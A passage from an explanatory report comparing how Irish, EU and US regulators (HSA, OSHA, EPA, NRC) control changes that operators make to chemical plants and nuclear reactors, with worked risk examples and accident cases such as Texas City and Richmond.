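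| Chance of a major leak in a year | 110 in a million | 110 in a million |
| Vapour 10 metres from the bund | 2,000 parts per million | 1,200 parts per million |
| Share of people there who would die | 3% | 8.5% |
| Yearly risk to someone who is always there | 3.3 in a million | 9.35 in a million |
| Yearly risk to someone there a quarter of the time | 0.8 in a million | 2.3 in a million |

Y produces less vapour but is far more poisonous, so the risk nearly triples. A screening test that looked only at tonnage or new equipment would have missed this increase. No one is there more than a quarter of the time, and for a person who is there that long, the risk rises from just under 1 in a million to more than double that. The operator must then look for extra safety measures and give HSA a solid justification if it doesn't intend to adopt them.

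The category depends heavily on an assumption about how people move around the site. If nobody spent more than a tenth of the time near the tank, the risk with Y would be about 0.9 in a million and the operator would have nothing more to justify. HSA also lets the operator refine its estimate, for instance by allowing for wind direction. The leak frequency comes from HSA's general tables and doesn't reflect the condition of this tank. So although numerical criteria define a significant risk, an operator and an inspector can still disagree about the inputs to the calculation.

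HSA then considers the same tank at the edge of the site. The point 10 metres away is now outside the fence, where HSA assumes that someone could always be present, so the full risk of 9.35 in a million applies. With ten people nearby, the test for multiple deaths gives about 60, well under the 450 that calls for a fuller study. HSA would refer the change to the planners and advise them that it was "not against" it. The same change of liquid might therefore need only HSA's agreement at one site but a planning decision at another.

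In another example, a warehouse operator plans to store up to 10 tonnes of a solid that can explode in a fire. It estimates the risk to the most exposed employee at 54 in a million and argues that this is as low as reasonably practicable. HSA would object that the operator hadn't considered obvious measures such as sprinklers or a separate building. The operator also left the fire brigade out of its assessment, though a crew would almost certainly be fighting the fire when the material exploded. With six firefighters present, five would probably die, and the test for multiple deaths gives 750. An operator that only had to send a notice could have taken delivery of the material before anyone pointed this out.

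### Does an Irish operator need permission?

HSA writes as though operators need its approval, stating in the main part of its guidance that they may proceed with a change only if it has given "formal permission". Moriarty likewise told operators in a 2018 presentation of the guidance, *Guidance on "Significant Modifications" under the COMAH regulations*, that HSA would not permit a change unless they could show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

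The Regulations are narrower than the guidance. Regulation 24 stops a change only when HSA has told the operator to wait, either for specified safety measures or for the planners. If HSA misses its four-week deadline, the operator would have to keep waiting under the guidance, but under the Regulations it could argue that it had given proper notice and was free to start. Few operators will want to make that argument to the authority that inspects them, so in practice the Irish system probably works much like prior acceptance with a short deadline.

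HSA also asks operators to submit before they make "irrevocable decisions", so that its comments can still affect the design. However, its four-week period begins only when it has the appropriate documents.

### The same plant under pollution law

Many chemical plants also need a permit for their emissions, and the European rule for changing a permitted plant is stricter. Article 20 of *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), the Industrial Emissions Directive, as worded at the end of 2020, requires the operator to inform the authority of any planned change that may have consequences for the environment. The authority then updates the permit where appropriate. But the operator may not make a "substantial change" without a permit that covers it.

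A change is automatically substantial if the capacity it adds would be enough by itself to bring a plant of that type under the Directive. Suppose the threshold were 100 tonnes a day. A plant that grew from 150 to 260 tonnes would have made a substantial change, because the extra 110 tonnes would need a permit on their own. Growing to 240 tonnes would add only 90, so it wouldn't count automatically, though the authority might still judge the change substantial for other reasons. This threshold is easier to apply than the Seveso wording, but an operator can stay under it by expanding in two steps.

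A company that adds a large reactor may therefore have to wait for a permit because of the reactor's routine emissions, but it need only inform the authority about the explosion risk. In practice the project can't start until the slower procedure has finished, which gives the safety regulator extra time to read the updated safety report. The regulator doesn't get this extra time when a change raises the accident risk but has little effect on emissions, as the switch from X to Y might.

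### Fewer notices than the regulator expected

Advance notice works only if operators recognise which changes to report, and early experience in Britain was discouraging. In *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8*, Beals (2004), an HSE inspector, reported that under the previous version of the Regulations, which took effect in 1999, the authority had received far fewer safety report revisions prompted by changes than it had expected.

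He suggested that operators had been busy writing their first safety reports and may not have understood what the trigger was. The wording then was "significant repercussions", and Beals thought operators needed more guidance on what it meant. He thought companies were probably still reassessing their risks, but that the results weren't reaching the safety reports. According to an article in the trade magazine SHP, many companies also didn't realise that the duty to review went beyond the five-yearly exercise.

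The missing revisions only postponed the authority's work. Beals expected a "hump" in the workload in February 2005, when the first group of reports reached their fifth anniversary and operators would have to make all the revisions they had missed. A larger group was due a year later. Some operators added to the workload by assuming that they had to resubmit the whole report. Beals noted that some assessments had taken longer than expected, though he gave no figures. The authority planned to assess every necessary revision, starting with a quick read to decide how much attention each one deserved, and to do more of the checking during site visits.

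This evidence is more than twenty years old and comes from the early years of the rules, so it is a poor guide to how well British operators report changes today. Uncertainty about the wording has persisted. HSA points out that neither the Directive nor the Irish Regulations contain the term "significant modification", and that the Regulations are "not entirely explicit" about which changes they cover. It drew up its numerical guidance with a working group that included Pfizer, Intel and Eli Lilly.

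Even with clearer criteria, the operator still makes the first decision. In another of HSA's examples, a fuel terminal that had notified HSA of only 12,000 cubic metres of petrol doubles its storage by filling an existing tank to its full capacity of 24,000. The operator logs the change as not significant, even though a tank failure would now spill much more petrol over the bund and the number of petrol tankers in the loading bay has also doubled. One argument for the operator's decision is that leak frequencies are calculated per tank, and there are no new tanks.

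The inspector finds the entry in the log during a routine visit, prohibits storage above the notified quantity and tells the operator to submit the change properly. By then the terminal may have been storing the extra petrol for some time. By default, the Directive requires a visit at least once a year to upper-tier sites and every three years to lower-tier ones, but an authority can set a different interval if it has assessed the hazards systematically.

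## Chemical plants in the US, where the company keeps the records

The Irish fuel terminal recorded its change in its own log, and the regulator found out on a routine visit. US federal law treats most changes to a chemical plant roughly the same way. The company assesses the change, keeps the paperwork and starts up. It sends nothing to the workplace safety regulator, but for some changes it must send the environmental regulator an updated plan, usually within six months.

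### What OSHA requires before a change

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, introduced the rule in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). It applies to processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. California, Washington and some other states enforce their own versions, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

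Paragraph (l) of eCFR's current *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the company to write and follow a procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. It has no test of significance, so an American company has to put even a small change through its procedure, whereas a British or Irish operator first asks whether a change is material or could have significant consequences.

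The only exclusion is for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn valve for another that meets the same specification is therefore not a change, but it is a change if the new valve's seal is made of a material outside the specification. The exclusion depends on how complete the specification is, because a property it omits can vary without the replacement counting as a change.

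Before any change, the procedure must address five matters. The bypass pipe at Flixborough shows what each would involve.

| What the procedure must address | Question about the bypass pipe |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why should a pipe of this shape, supported this way, withstand the pressure? |
| Impact on safety and health | How much could escape if it failed, and who works nearby? |
| Changes to operating procedures | How do operators run the plant with one reactor missing? |
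| Time period | When must the bypass come out? |
| Authorisation | Who has to approve it? |

The rule leaves the answers to the company, and also lets it choose who assesses a change. For its first hazard analysis of a process, and for the update every five years, the company must use a recognised method and a team that includes expertise in engineering and operations. Paragraph (l) has no such requirement, so a single engineer could assess a change. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee the mix of specialists that Mundy thought necessary to catch Flixborough's cooling-water mistake.

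Once the company has authorised the change, it must inform and train the affected workers, including contractors, before start-up, and update the technical information and operating procedures. If the change is significant enough to alter the technical information, the company must also carry out a safety review before it brings hazardous chemicals into the process. The review confirms that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are in place, that workers are trained and that the company followed paragraph (l).

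The company sends none of these documents to OSHA. Paragraph (l) sets no minimum time for keeping the file on a change, but the company must keep its hazard analyses for the life of the process.

The list of changes in paragraph (l) also omits organisational changes, such as a new owner or a smaller maintenance crew, though these may lead to changes in procedures, which are on the list. HSE, by contrast, treats the sale of a platform or a major change of contractor as a possible material change.

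### What EPA learns, and when

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme to protect people outside the plants. It covers over 11,000 facilities, according to The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*. Each facility submits a risk management plan that describes its worst-case release, its five-year accident history and its prevention measures. Sections 68.190 and 68.195 of eCFR's *Risk Management Plan* set the deadlines for keeping the plan current.

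| Event | Deadline for the company to update or correct its plan |
|---|---|
| A regulated substance first exceeds its threshold in a process | The day it does so |
| A change requires a revised hazard analysis | Six months after the change |
| A change requires a revised analysis of effects outside the site | Six months after the change |
| A change moves a process to a different programme level | Six months after the change |
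| A reportable accident | Six months after the accident, or the next update if sooner |
| A change of emergency contact | One month |
| None of these | Five years |

American companies mostly notify the regulator after the change. A company that started up a modified unit on 1 March could send its plan on 1 September, whereas a Seveso operator must send its updates before a modification.

Section 68.36, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Review and update*, requires a company to revise its analysis of effects outside the site when it can expect a change to at least double or halve the "distance to the endpoint". This is the distance at which a toxic cloud, fire or blast has weakened to a set level. If the distance were one mile, a change that extended it to 1.9 miles wouldn't require a revised analysis, though many more people might live inside the larger circle. If the company then compared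 a second change only with the 1.9 miles, it could extend the distance to 3.6 miles, still without revising the analysis. Comparing each change with the last submitted analysis would prevent this and seems the more sensible reading.

OSHA's rule requires companies to update their hazard analysis every five years but doesn't specify which changes require an earlier update, so each company largely decides for itself whether it has to tell EPA about a change.

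The plan also contains little about individual changes. For the most hazardous category of process, the company reports the date of the latest change that went through its change procedure. A plant that made 200 changes in a year would report one date, with no description of the change or its assessment.

When a change triggers an update to a company's plan, the five-year period restarts, whereas HSE does not let a material change postpone an offshore operator's review. The American approach is fairly defensible because the company updates the whole plan. But EPA doesn't have to accept the update, so the period restarts even if nobody at the agency has read it.

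### A rule in constant revision

EPA's programme dates from 1996. In 2017 EPA added requirements on accident prevention and public information, but it paused key provisions and in 2019 rescinded or modified some of them, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). It restored many of them in 2024. The 2024 amendments require some plants to study safer technologies and, in some circumstances, to bring in outside auditors. They also give workers a larger role, including authority to stop unsafe work. Companies must comply with most of these provisions by 10 May 2027 and with the changes to the plan's contents by 10 May 2028, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

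EPA proposed in February 2026 to rescind or modify many of these provisions. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May. In August the firm expected a final rule late in 2026 and advised companies to keep following the existing rules until then.

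The fourteen subjects listed in EPA's 2026 proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, don't include management of change or the six-month deadlines, so the basic change rule isn't part of the dispute. The proposal would affect how outsiders find out about a bad change, because it would narrow or remove the new audits and drop the 2024 requirement for a system for workers to report unresolved safety concerns.

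EPA bases its case for the rollback partly on accident figures. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before companies had to comply with the main 2024 provisions, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45 per cent drop suggests that the older rules, or something else, were reducing accidents, but it doesn't show whether accidents would have fallen further with outside audits. Critics told The New Lede that the remaining danger justifies more protection, pointing to an estimated 177 million Americans who live in areas that an accident could reach.

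### How a regulator finds out about a bad change

With no filing to read, OSHA has to learn about a change from an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

Planned inspections have been rare. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that OSHA had carried out only nine of its comprehensive planned inspections under the process safety rule in the previous ten years, none of them at a refinery. OSHA then started a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007. Across the wider industry, if inspectors made 500 thorough visits a year to the 11,000 facilities in EPA's programme, each facility could expect one every 22 years.

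An inspector at a plant with hundreds of changes a year can't read every file, and will probably take a sample and check that each file covers the five matters. This check finds missing paperwork more reliably than poor engineering judgement, and it won't find a change that nobody recorded.

Workers are better placed to notice an unrecorded change. OSHA's rule gives employees and their representatives access to the hazard analyses and all the other information the company must produce, and they can ask OSHA to inspect. But they have to recognise the danger and be willing to complain about their employer.

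The remaining source is accidents. Two of the Board's investigations show how a change can go wrong at different points in the procedure.

In November 1998 a storm cut the power to the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, while operators were filling a coke drum, a tall vessel in which hot heavy oil turns into solid coke. They would normally have cooled the drum with steam and water, but the line had plugged, so they decided to let it cool on its own. When they opened it about a day and a half later, the oil inside was still hot enough to ignite on contact with air, and six workers died. Leaving out the steam and water changed the operating procedure, even though nobody had installed new equipment. The US Chemical Safety Board cited the case in urging companies to apply management of change to abnormal situations, when people improvise under pressure and are least likely to think of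 following a formal process.

At Texas City, BP did start the procedure. In 2004 a team reviewed a plan to put a contractor's office trailer near the isomerisation unit, which processes petrol components. BP's rules called for further analysis of the location if a trailer was within 350 feet (about 107 metres) of a process unit. The team didn't do this analysis, and contractors moved in before BP had given final approval. On 23 March 2005 the unit released flammable liquid and vapour, which exploded. All 15 people who died were in or around trailers.

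A regulator notified of the office trailer in advance might have asked for the missing analysis. It might equally have ignored the notice, since nothing in the process had changed. The Board recommended that OSHA extend paragraph (l) to organisational changes such as mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. As of August 2026, the paragraph still doesn't mention them.

### The Richmond fire and the proposal for a safety case

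On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Hot hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 escaped. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

The Board's staff used the investigation to challenge the whole American model. In a draft report of December 2013, they proposed that California replace its process safety rules for refineries with a safety-case regime like the one the UK uses offshore.

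The staff mainly argued that the existing rules required companies to carry out activities, such as analysing hazards and writing procedures, but not to reduce risk to any particular level. A company could complete a hazard analysis, decline its recommendations and still comply. Under a safety case, it would have to show that it had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable, and specialists at the regulator would test that claim before any accident. The staff also pointed to the state's thin oversight. Between 2006 and the fire, California's regulator made three planned inspections of the Richmond refinery, which took 150 inspector-hours in all and led to no citations.

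Opponents used the same figure to argue that a regulator able to spare only 150 hours in six years had neither the people nor the expertise to judge safety cases, and that accepting them without proper scrutiny would give refineries an official endorsement they hadn't earned. Some doubted the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Others worried that designing a new regime would take years and delay improvements to the existing rules that a state working group was already preparing.

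At a public meeting in Richmond on 15 January 2014, the Board voted two to one not to adopt the draft. Its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, supported the proposal, but Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg wanted further work first.

The doubts about evidence were reasonable, because the British risk estimates and leak figures show little about the effect of acceptance. The objection about capacity is weaker, at least for changes. California had only about 15 refineries. If each had one material change accepted every four to six years, as British installations do at most, the state would have had about three or four to assess a year. Refineries probably change more often than platforms, but the number of changes needing acceptance would depend on the state's threshold. The heavy burden would have come in the first round, when every refinery submitted its case at once.

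The fire itself was weak evidence that changes should wait for a regulator. Sulphur compounds in the oil had been thinning the pipe for decades. The section that failed corroded faster because it contained little silicon, but the pipe's specification set no minimum for silicon, so another low-silicon section could have counted as a replacement in kind. The sulphur content of the refinery's crude oil had also risen over the years but stayed within the unit's design limit, so Chevron had no obvious point at which to declare a change. Its own specialists had recommended inspecting pipes like this one more closely, but the company hadn't done so on this line.

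A safety case regime would have covered these problems only through its general duty to reduce risk and its periodic reviews, as with corroding pipes offshore.

### What California adopted instead

In its later report on regulation, the Board dropped the demand for a safety case and asked California to strengthen its existing rules with goals for reducing risk. The state's refinery rule, section 5189.1 of its workplace safety regulations, took effect on 1 October 2017. It kept the record-keeping model but required the company to do much more before making a change.

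As adopted, the rule defined a "major change" as a new process, new equipment or a new hazardous material, operation outside established safe limits, or any alteration that created or worsened a process hazard. Before a major change, the refinery had to analyse its options in a fixed order of preference, starting with removing the hazard and ending with procedures that rely on people. Where corrosion or other damage was possible, it also had to review how that damage might affect the equipment. This review targeted the kind of failure that had caused the Richmond fire.

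The rule also covered the organisational changes that the Board had wanted OSHA to include. A refinery had to assess the effect on safety before it cut staffing, changed shift lengths or increased people's responsibilities by 15 per cent or more, if the change would last longer than 90 days.

A 2014 California law requires refineries to give the state regulator a schedule each September of the following year's planned turnarounds. Turnarounds are long shutdowns in which refineries do much of their major work. An inspector can therefore ask for the documents on a large modification before the work starts, but the refinery doesn't need the inspector's agreement to go ahead.

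## US nuclear plants, where a test decides which changes need approval

Nuclear operators in the US also make most changes without prior approval and keep records of them. But 10 CFR 50.59, a section of the federal energy regulations, requires them to test each change in writing against a set of criteria. If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making it. Some version of this rule has existed since 1962.

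### What counts as a change

The baseline document is the plant's final safety analysis report, which the NRC relied on when it licensed the plant. The report describes the equipment and procedures and contains the calculations that show how the plant would cope with a set of assumed accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe.

The current section 50.59, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will be achieved. A design function is roughly a job that the safety analysis relies on. Fitting a slower valve in an emergency cooling system is therefore a change, and so is redoing a safety calculation without altering the plant, but repainting a corridor is not.

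Procedures count too, including the response times the report assumes. If the report assumes that staff will close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm, a new procedure that allows fifteen is a change. The rule also covers tests and experiments that use equipment outside the plant's design basis, the conditions and limits its designers planned for.

The operator has to update the report periodically. Between updates, it must treat the report as if it included every change made under section 50.59 since the last update. A change in December therefore has to pass the test against the plant as it stood after the changes in March and July, which keeps engineers from starting with an out-of-date description.

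### The eight criteria

A change needs a licence amendment, which is the NRC's form of prior acceptance, if it would alter the technical specifications or if it meets any one of eight criteria. The technical specifications are operating limits that form part of the licence, such as the number of standby pumps that must be ready for use.

| Subject | The operator needs an amendment if the change would |
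|---|---|
| Accident frequency | make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent |
| Equipment reliability | make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely |
| Accident consequences | make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse |
| Malfunction consequences | make the consequences of a malfunction in the report more than minimally worse |
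| New accidents | make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover |
| New malfunction results | make possible a malfunction whose result the report doesn't cover |
| Barrier limits | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel's metal casing |
| Analysis method | depart from a method of calculation that the report describes |

The criteria on frequency, reliability and consequences allow a minimal increase, but the regulation doesn't define "minimal" and leaves its meaning to guidance. The criteria on new accidents and new malfunction results have no such allowance. If a change could cause either kind of outcome and the report hasn't covered it, the change goes to NRC, however unlikely or mild the operator thinks the outcome would be.

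The criterion on analysis methods has two exceptions. An operator may alter part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more pessimistic, and it may switch to another method that NRC has already approved for the same use.

For every change it makes under the rule without an amendment, the operator must write an evaluation explaining why none of the criteria applied. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months it sends NRC a report with a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. This is notification after the change, and a mistaken evaluation could stand for nearly two years before NRC saw even a summary.

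### Two changes put through the test

The following examples are invented. Suppose a plant's safety analysis and technical specifications both require its emergency cooling system to deliver water within 30 seconds of a pipe break. The pump takes 14 seconds to reach speed and a valve then takes 10 seconds to open, so the water arrives after 24 seconds. The manufacturer has stopped making the valve, and the replacement takes 12 seconds to open.

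The same operator also wants to replace the ageing controllers on two standby pumps. Each pump has its own controller, and the safety report analyses what happens if one controller fails and the other pump keeps running. The new digital controllers are more reliable, but they run identical software, so one programming error could stop both pumps at once.

| Subject | Slower valve | Digital controllers |
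|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | No change, since the valve acts only after an accident | No change, since the pumps start only after an accident |
| Equipment reliability | The new valve fails no more often | Each controller fails less often |
| Accident consequences | Water arrives after 26 seconds, within the 30 that the analysis assumes | No change |
| Malfunction consequences | A stuck valve has the same effect as before | Losing one pump has the same effect as before |
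| New accidents | None | None |
| New malfunction results | None | The plant could lose both pumps |
| Barrier limits | The fuel gets no hotter than the report assumes | No change |
| Analysis method | Same calculation | Same calculation |
| Outcome | The operator installs the valve | The operator applies for an amendment |

If the paperwork for the valve and the controllers is ready on 1 March, the operator can fit the valve that day. For the controllers, NRC first does an acceptance review, which generally takes about 30 days, and its usual schedule then allows 12 months for the safety evaluation. The operator might have to wait until the end of March the following year to install the controllers, even though they could well make the plant safer.

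The test decides who reviews a change, not whether the change is safe, so this isn't a defect in it. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a paper from NRC's staff to its commissioners, called the rule "a regulatory threshold" and distinguished it from a test of safety or acceptability. The controllers go to NRC because NRC didn't consider the loss of both pumps in its original approval. The valve doesn't, because that approval already covers any delay up to 30 seconds. The operator still has to show under other rules that the valve is fit for its job.

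Until 1999, the regulation called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question", which makes the change sound dangerous. NRC dropped the phrase in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice of the rule that introduced the present criteria, so that people wouldn't confuse a finding about safety with a finding about who has to review the change.

In 1999 NRC agreed that operators could start installing a modification before it was approved, provided that the installation and any testing don't themselves break the technical specifications or meet one of the criteria. Operators had asked for this because large modifications can take months or years to install. The operator bears the risk that NRC will refuse the new controllers, in which case it has to alter them or do without. This reduces the burden of waiting but, as with late offshore submissions, leaves the reviewer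 less influence over the design.

### Millstone and the argument over words

In 1995 NRC recognised that the operator of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelling it in a way that went outside its design basis and didn't match the analysis and assumptions in the plant's safety report. NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, raised questions about the rules that let operators change their plants without approval, and the staff began a review of section 50.59 that led to Thompson's paper in February 1997.

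Thompson reported that day-to-day difficulties arose where NRC staff and operators interpreted unclear wording differently. At the time, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction in the report "may be increased". The staff took this literally, requiring approval even if it was uncertain whether an accident had become more likely, and for any rise in radiation above the figure in the report.

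Many operators used 1989 industry guidance that sometimes allowed them to make a change without approval even though its consequences exceeded the figure in the plant's safety report. If the report calculated a dose of 50 units at the site boundary, against a legal limit of 250, and a change raised it to 51, an operator could have followed the guidance in good faith and still breached the rule as NRC's staff read it. The staff thought the industry's process was generally sound but couldn't endorse the document, and warned that operators who followed it on this point could face enforcement. Any threshold defined in words can lead to this kind of dispute, including those that AI developers write for themselves.

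The old rule also required approval if a change reduced the "margin of safety", but didn't make clear where the margin started. The staff measured it from the limit NRC had accepted when it licensed the plant or, if there was no explicit limit, from the value calculated in the safety report. For example, a change that raised a vessel's calculated peak pressure from 80 units to 90 would leave the margin intact if NRC had recorded a limit of 100, but would need approval if NRC had recorded no limit. The same change to identical vessels could therefore need approval at one plant but not at another, depending on what a reviewer had recorded decades earlier.

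The review also found that NRC had not enforced the duty to update safety reports strictly enough to ensure that they included every new analysis. Operators had modified their plants in response to new requirements, and some of these modifications never got into the reports. Since the rule covers only what the report describes, later changes to the same equipment could escape the test. Some operators had also deleted passages that they considered unimportant. The staff's position was that an operator could remove material only because the plant or procedure it described had changed, since otherwise a company could narrow the rule's scope by editing its report.

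The staff took a stricter position on neglected repairs than the British offshore rules, under which a corroding pipe isn't a material change. Thompson argued that if a nuclear operator finds a defect and doesn't fix it at the first reasonable opportunity, such as the next sufficiently long shutdown, the delay amounts to a decision to change the plant, and the operator must put the defect through the test as though it were a proposed change. If the defect met one of the criteria, the plant could usually keep running while the operator applied for an amendment within days, as long as all necessary equipment still worked. But once the plant shut down, it couldn't restart until the operator fixed the defect or NRC approved it.

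When NRC later proposed revising the regulation, one commenter asked it to state that the rule applied only to proposed changes, not to these "de facto" ones. The current definition of a change doesn't mention neglected repairs.

The NRC staff didn't conclude that operators were generally abusing their freedom. Thompson wrote that concerns had arisen in only a small share of the situations operators evaluated, and that inspections had found better evaluations since the industry issued its guidance. However, the staff were judging a system they ran themselves, and the mismatch at Millstone had become serious enough to reach the chairman before anyone reviewed the rule.

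### From any increase to more than a minimal one

The old wording left too much in dispute and required NRC approval for too many changes. If any possible increase requires approval, a change that raises the chance of an accident from 100 in a million to 100.1 in a million needs the same amendment as one that doubles it. Thompson noted that the process could be burdensome for changes with little safety significance and suggested allowing negligible increases without review.

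NRC proposed a new rule in October 1998 and issued the final version a year later. Sixty organisations and individuals commented on the proposal, 35 of them utilities with power reactors. Most supported the idea, though a few thought NRC only needed to endorse the industry's guidance. The final rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", split the old compound sentences into separate criteria and defined terms such as "change" in the regulation itself. The criteria on barrier limits and analysis methods replaced the one on margins.

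The definitions moved some of the argument from individual plants to public rule-making. One commenter objected that any later change of interpretation would need a new rule. That is a drawback if engineering knowledge changes quickly, but it also stops the regulator or the industry from quietly shifting the threshold for approval.

Minimal increases can still add up. Suppose guidance counted a 5 per cent increase as minimal, and an operator made ten changes that each raised the frequency of the same accident by 5 per cent. The accident would become about 63 per cent more frequent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each change would pass the test because the operator compares it with a report that already includes the previous ones. The regulation sets no limit on the total increase. Irish chemical operators, by contrast, have to calculate the total risk to an individual after each change they submit.

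### How many requests NRC receives

The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) covers April to June 2026 and gives a year of figures for operating reactors.

| Quarter | Amendment requests submitted | Reviews completed | Open at end of quarter | Reviews completed on the schedule given to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 | 94.6% |
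| October–December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 | 90.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 | 60.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 | 93.5% |
| Whole year | 456 | 355 | | |

The NRC counts 95 reactors operating in 2026, which gives an average of nearly five requests a year per reactor. A British offshore installation makes a submission of any kind once every four to six years. This comparison overstates how much more often serious changes occur at American reactors, because their operators need an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, even one that meets none of the eight criteria. NRC staff also handled 267 new requests of other kinds from operating reactors during the year, including exemptions, licence transfers and relief from engineering codes.

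The status report does not give a matching total for changes that operators made under section 50.59 without an amendment. Each plant lists those changes in its own report every two years. The figures therefore show how much work the test leaves for NRC, but not what share of all changes it allows without NRC approval.

The backlog of open requests grew by 61 per cent in nine months, partly because of a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, when NRC completed only 41 reviews in a quarter. At the year's average of 89 reviews a quarter, NRC would need about ten and a half months to review the 310 open requests. With about 45 more, it would need over a year, and could no longer meet a 12-month schedule for the average request without working faster.

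### The 12-month schedule and the people who have to meet it

Operators used to wait longer for amendments. Since 23 May 2025, the NRC has used the following schedules for amendments at operating reactors, measured from the end of the acceptance review to the final safety evaluation.

| Request | Months |
|---|---|
| Emergency and other urgent requests | 1 |
| Small power increase based on more accurate measurement | 6 |
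| Standard change to technical specifications, by a streamlined route | 7 |
| "Stretch" power increase | 9 |
| "Extended" power increase | 12 |
| Most others | 12 |

NRC reports that it completed 100 per cent of reviews on schedule in three of the last four quarters, and 98.4 per cent in the other. That record is partly due to the earlier schedule for the requests in its backlog, which allowed up to 24 months. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, two reviews took more than 12 months but counted as on time because NRC had accepted the requests under the earlier schedule.

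The schedule NRC gives each operator is a stricter measure of timeliness. NRC missed that schedule in 49 of the 124 reviews it completed between January and March 2026. Most of the 49 were only a few days late, and six overran by more than 10 per cent.

If NRC misses a schedule, it may have to report the delay to Congress, but the request is not automatically approved, so the change still has to wait. In May 2025 an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directed NRC to replace these non-binding schedules with fixed deadlines. NRC plans to do this in a later rule. It has already capped its fees for such reviews, effective 1 October 2026. A fixed deadline and a capped fee make an amendment more predictable for the operator, but may also give NRC a reason to stop asking questions on a difficult case.

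People with a recognised interest can also contest an amendment in a hearing, but Section 50.59 provides no hearing for a change that the operator approves itself. Under new procedural rules, amendment hearings will generally run on a 12-month track, and some simpler ones on a faster track. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), these rules apply to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026.

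The NRC has to do this work with fewer people. In the first nine months of the financial year that began in October 2025, it hired 72 people and lost 357. The net loss of 285 equals about 12 per cent of the 2,453 full-time staff-years it expects to use over the whole year. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

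When NRC has fewer reviewers, amendments take longer, which gives operators more reason to class a borderline change as minor. Having fewer inspectors also makes NRC less likely to catch an operator who classes a change wrongly. NRC didn't complete some of its planned inspections in 2025 because of the government shutdown. Inspection findings of all kinds fell from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, probably in part because of the missed inspections, so the drop can't be taken as evidence that plants became safer.

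### The 2026 proposal to use risk models

On 1 July 2026 NRC proposed a revision of its reactor rules in response to the executive order. NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The 553-page package contains 17 sets of measures. Two of its amendments would loosen section 50.59, and both are optional for operators.

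One amendment in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is minimal under the criteria on accident frequency and equipment reliability. This model combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often serious accidents would happen. Its main results are the expected frequencies of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactive material.

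An operator now asks whether a change would make a particular accident more frequent. Under the proposal, it could instead use a risk model to ask how much the change adds to the risk from the whole plant. Suppose a certain kind of pipe leak happens 1,000 times in a million reactor-years, but the safety systems nearly always prevent core damage, so it follows only once. Core damage from all causes happens 20 times in a million reactor-years. A change that made the leak 20 per cent more frequent might well count as more than a minimal increase today. In the risk model, it would raise the frequency of core damage by only 1 per cent, from 20 to 20.2 in a million, and the operator could argue that this is minimal.

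NRC would require a model that fully covers the change and that it has already found acceptable in an approved application. The operator would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, the practice of having several independent protections against the same accident. The other six criteria would not change, so the digital controllers in the earlier example would still need an amendment even if the model showed that they made core damage less likely.

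In 1999 the NRC considered allowing risk models in the test and decided against it, but left the possibility open. It now argues that the models have matured, that it already uses them to oversee plants and judge licence changes, and that they can reveal weaknesses the older style of analysis misses. It also argues that they would give consistent answers where engineers now rely on judgement.

Another argument for the models is that a figure for the whole plant makes it easier to see whether many small increases are adding up, provided that the operator keeps the model current and someone looks at the total.

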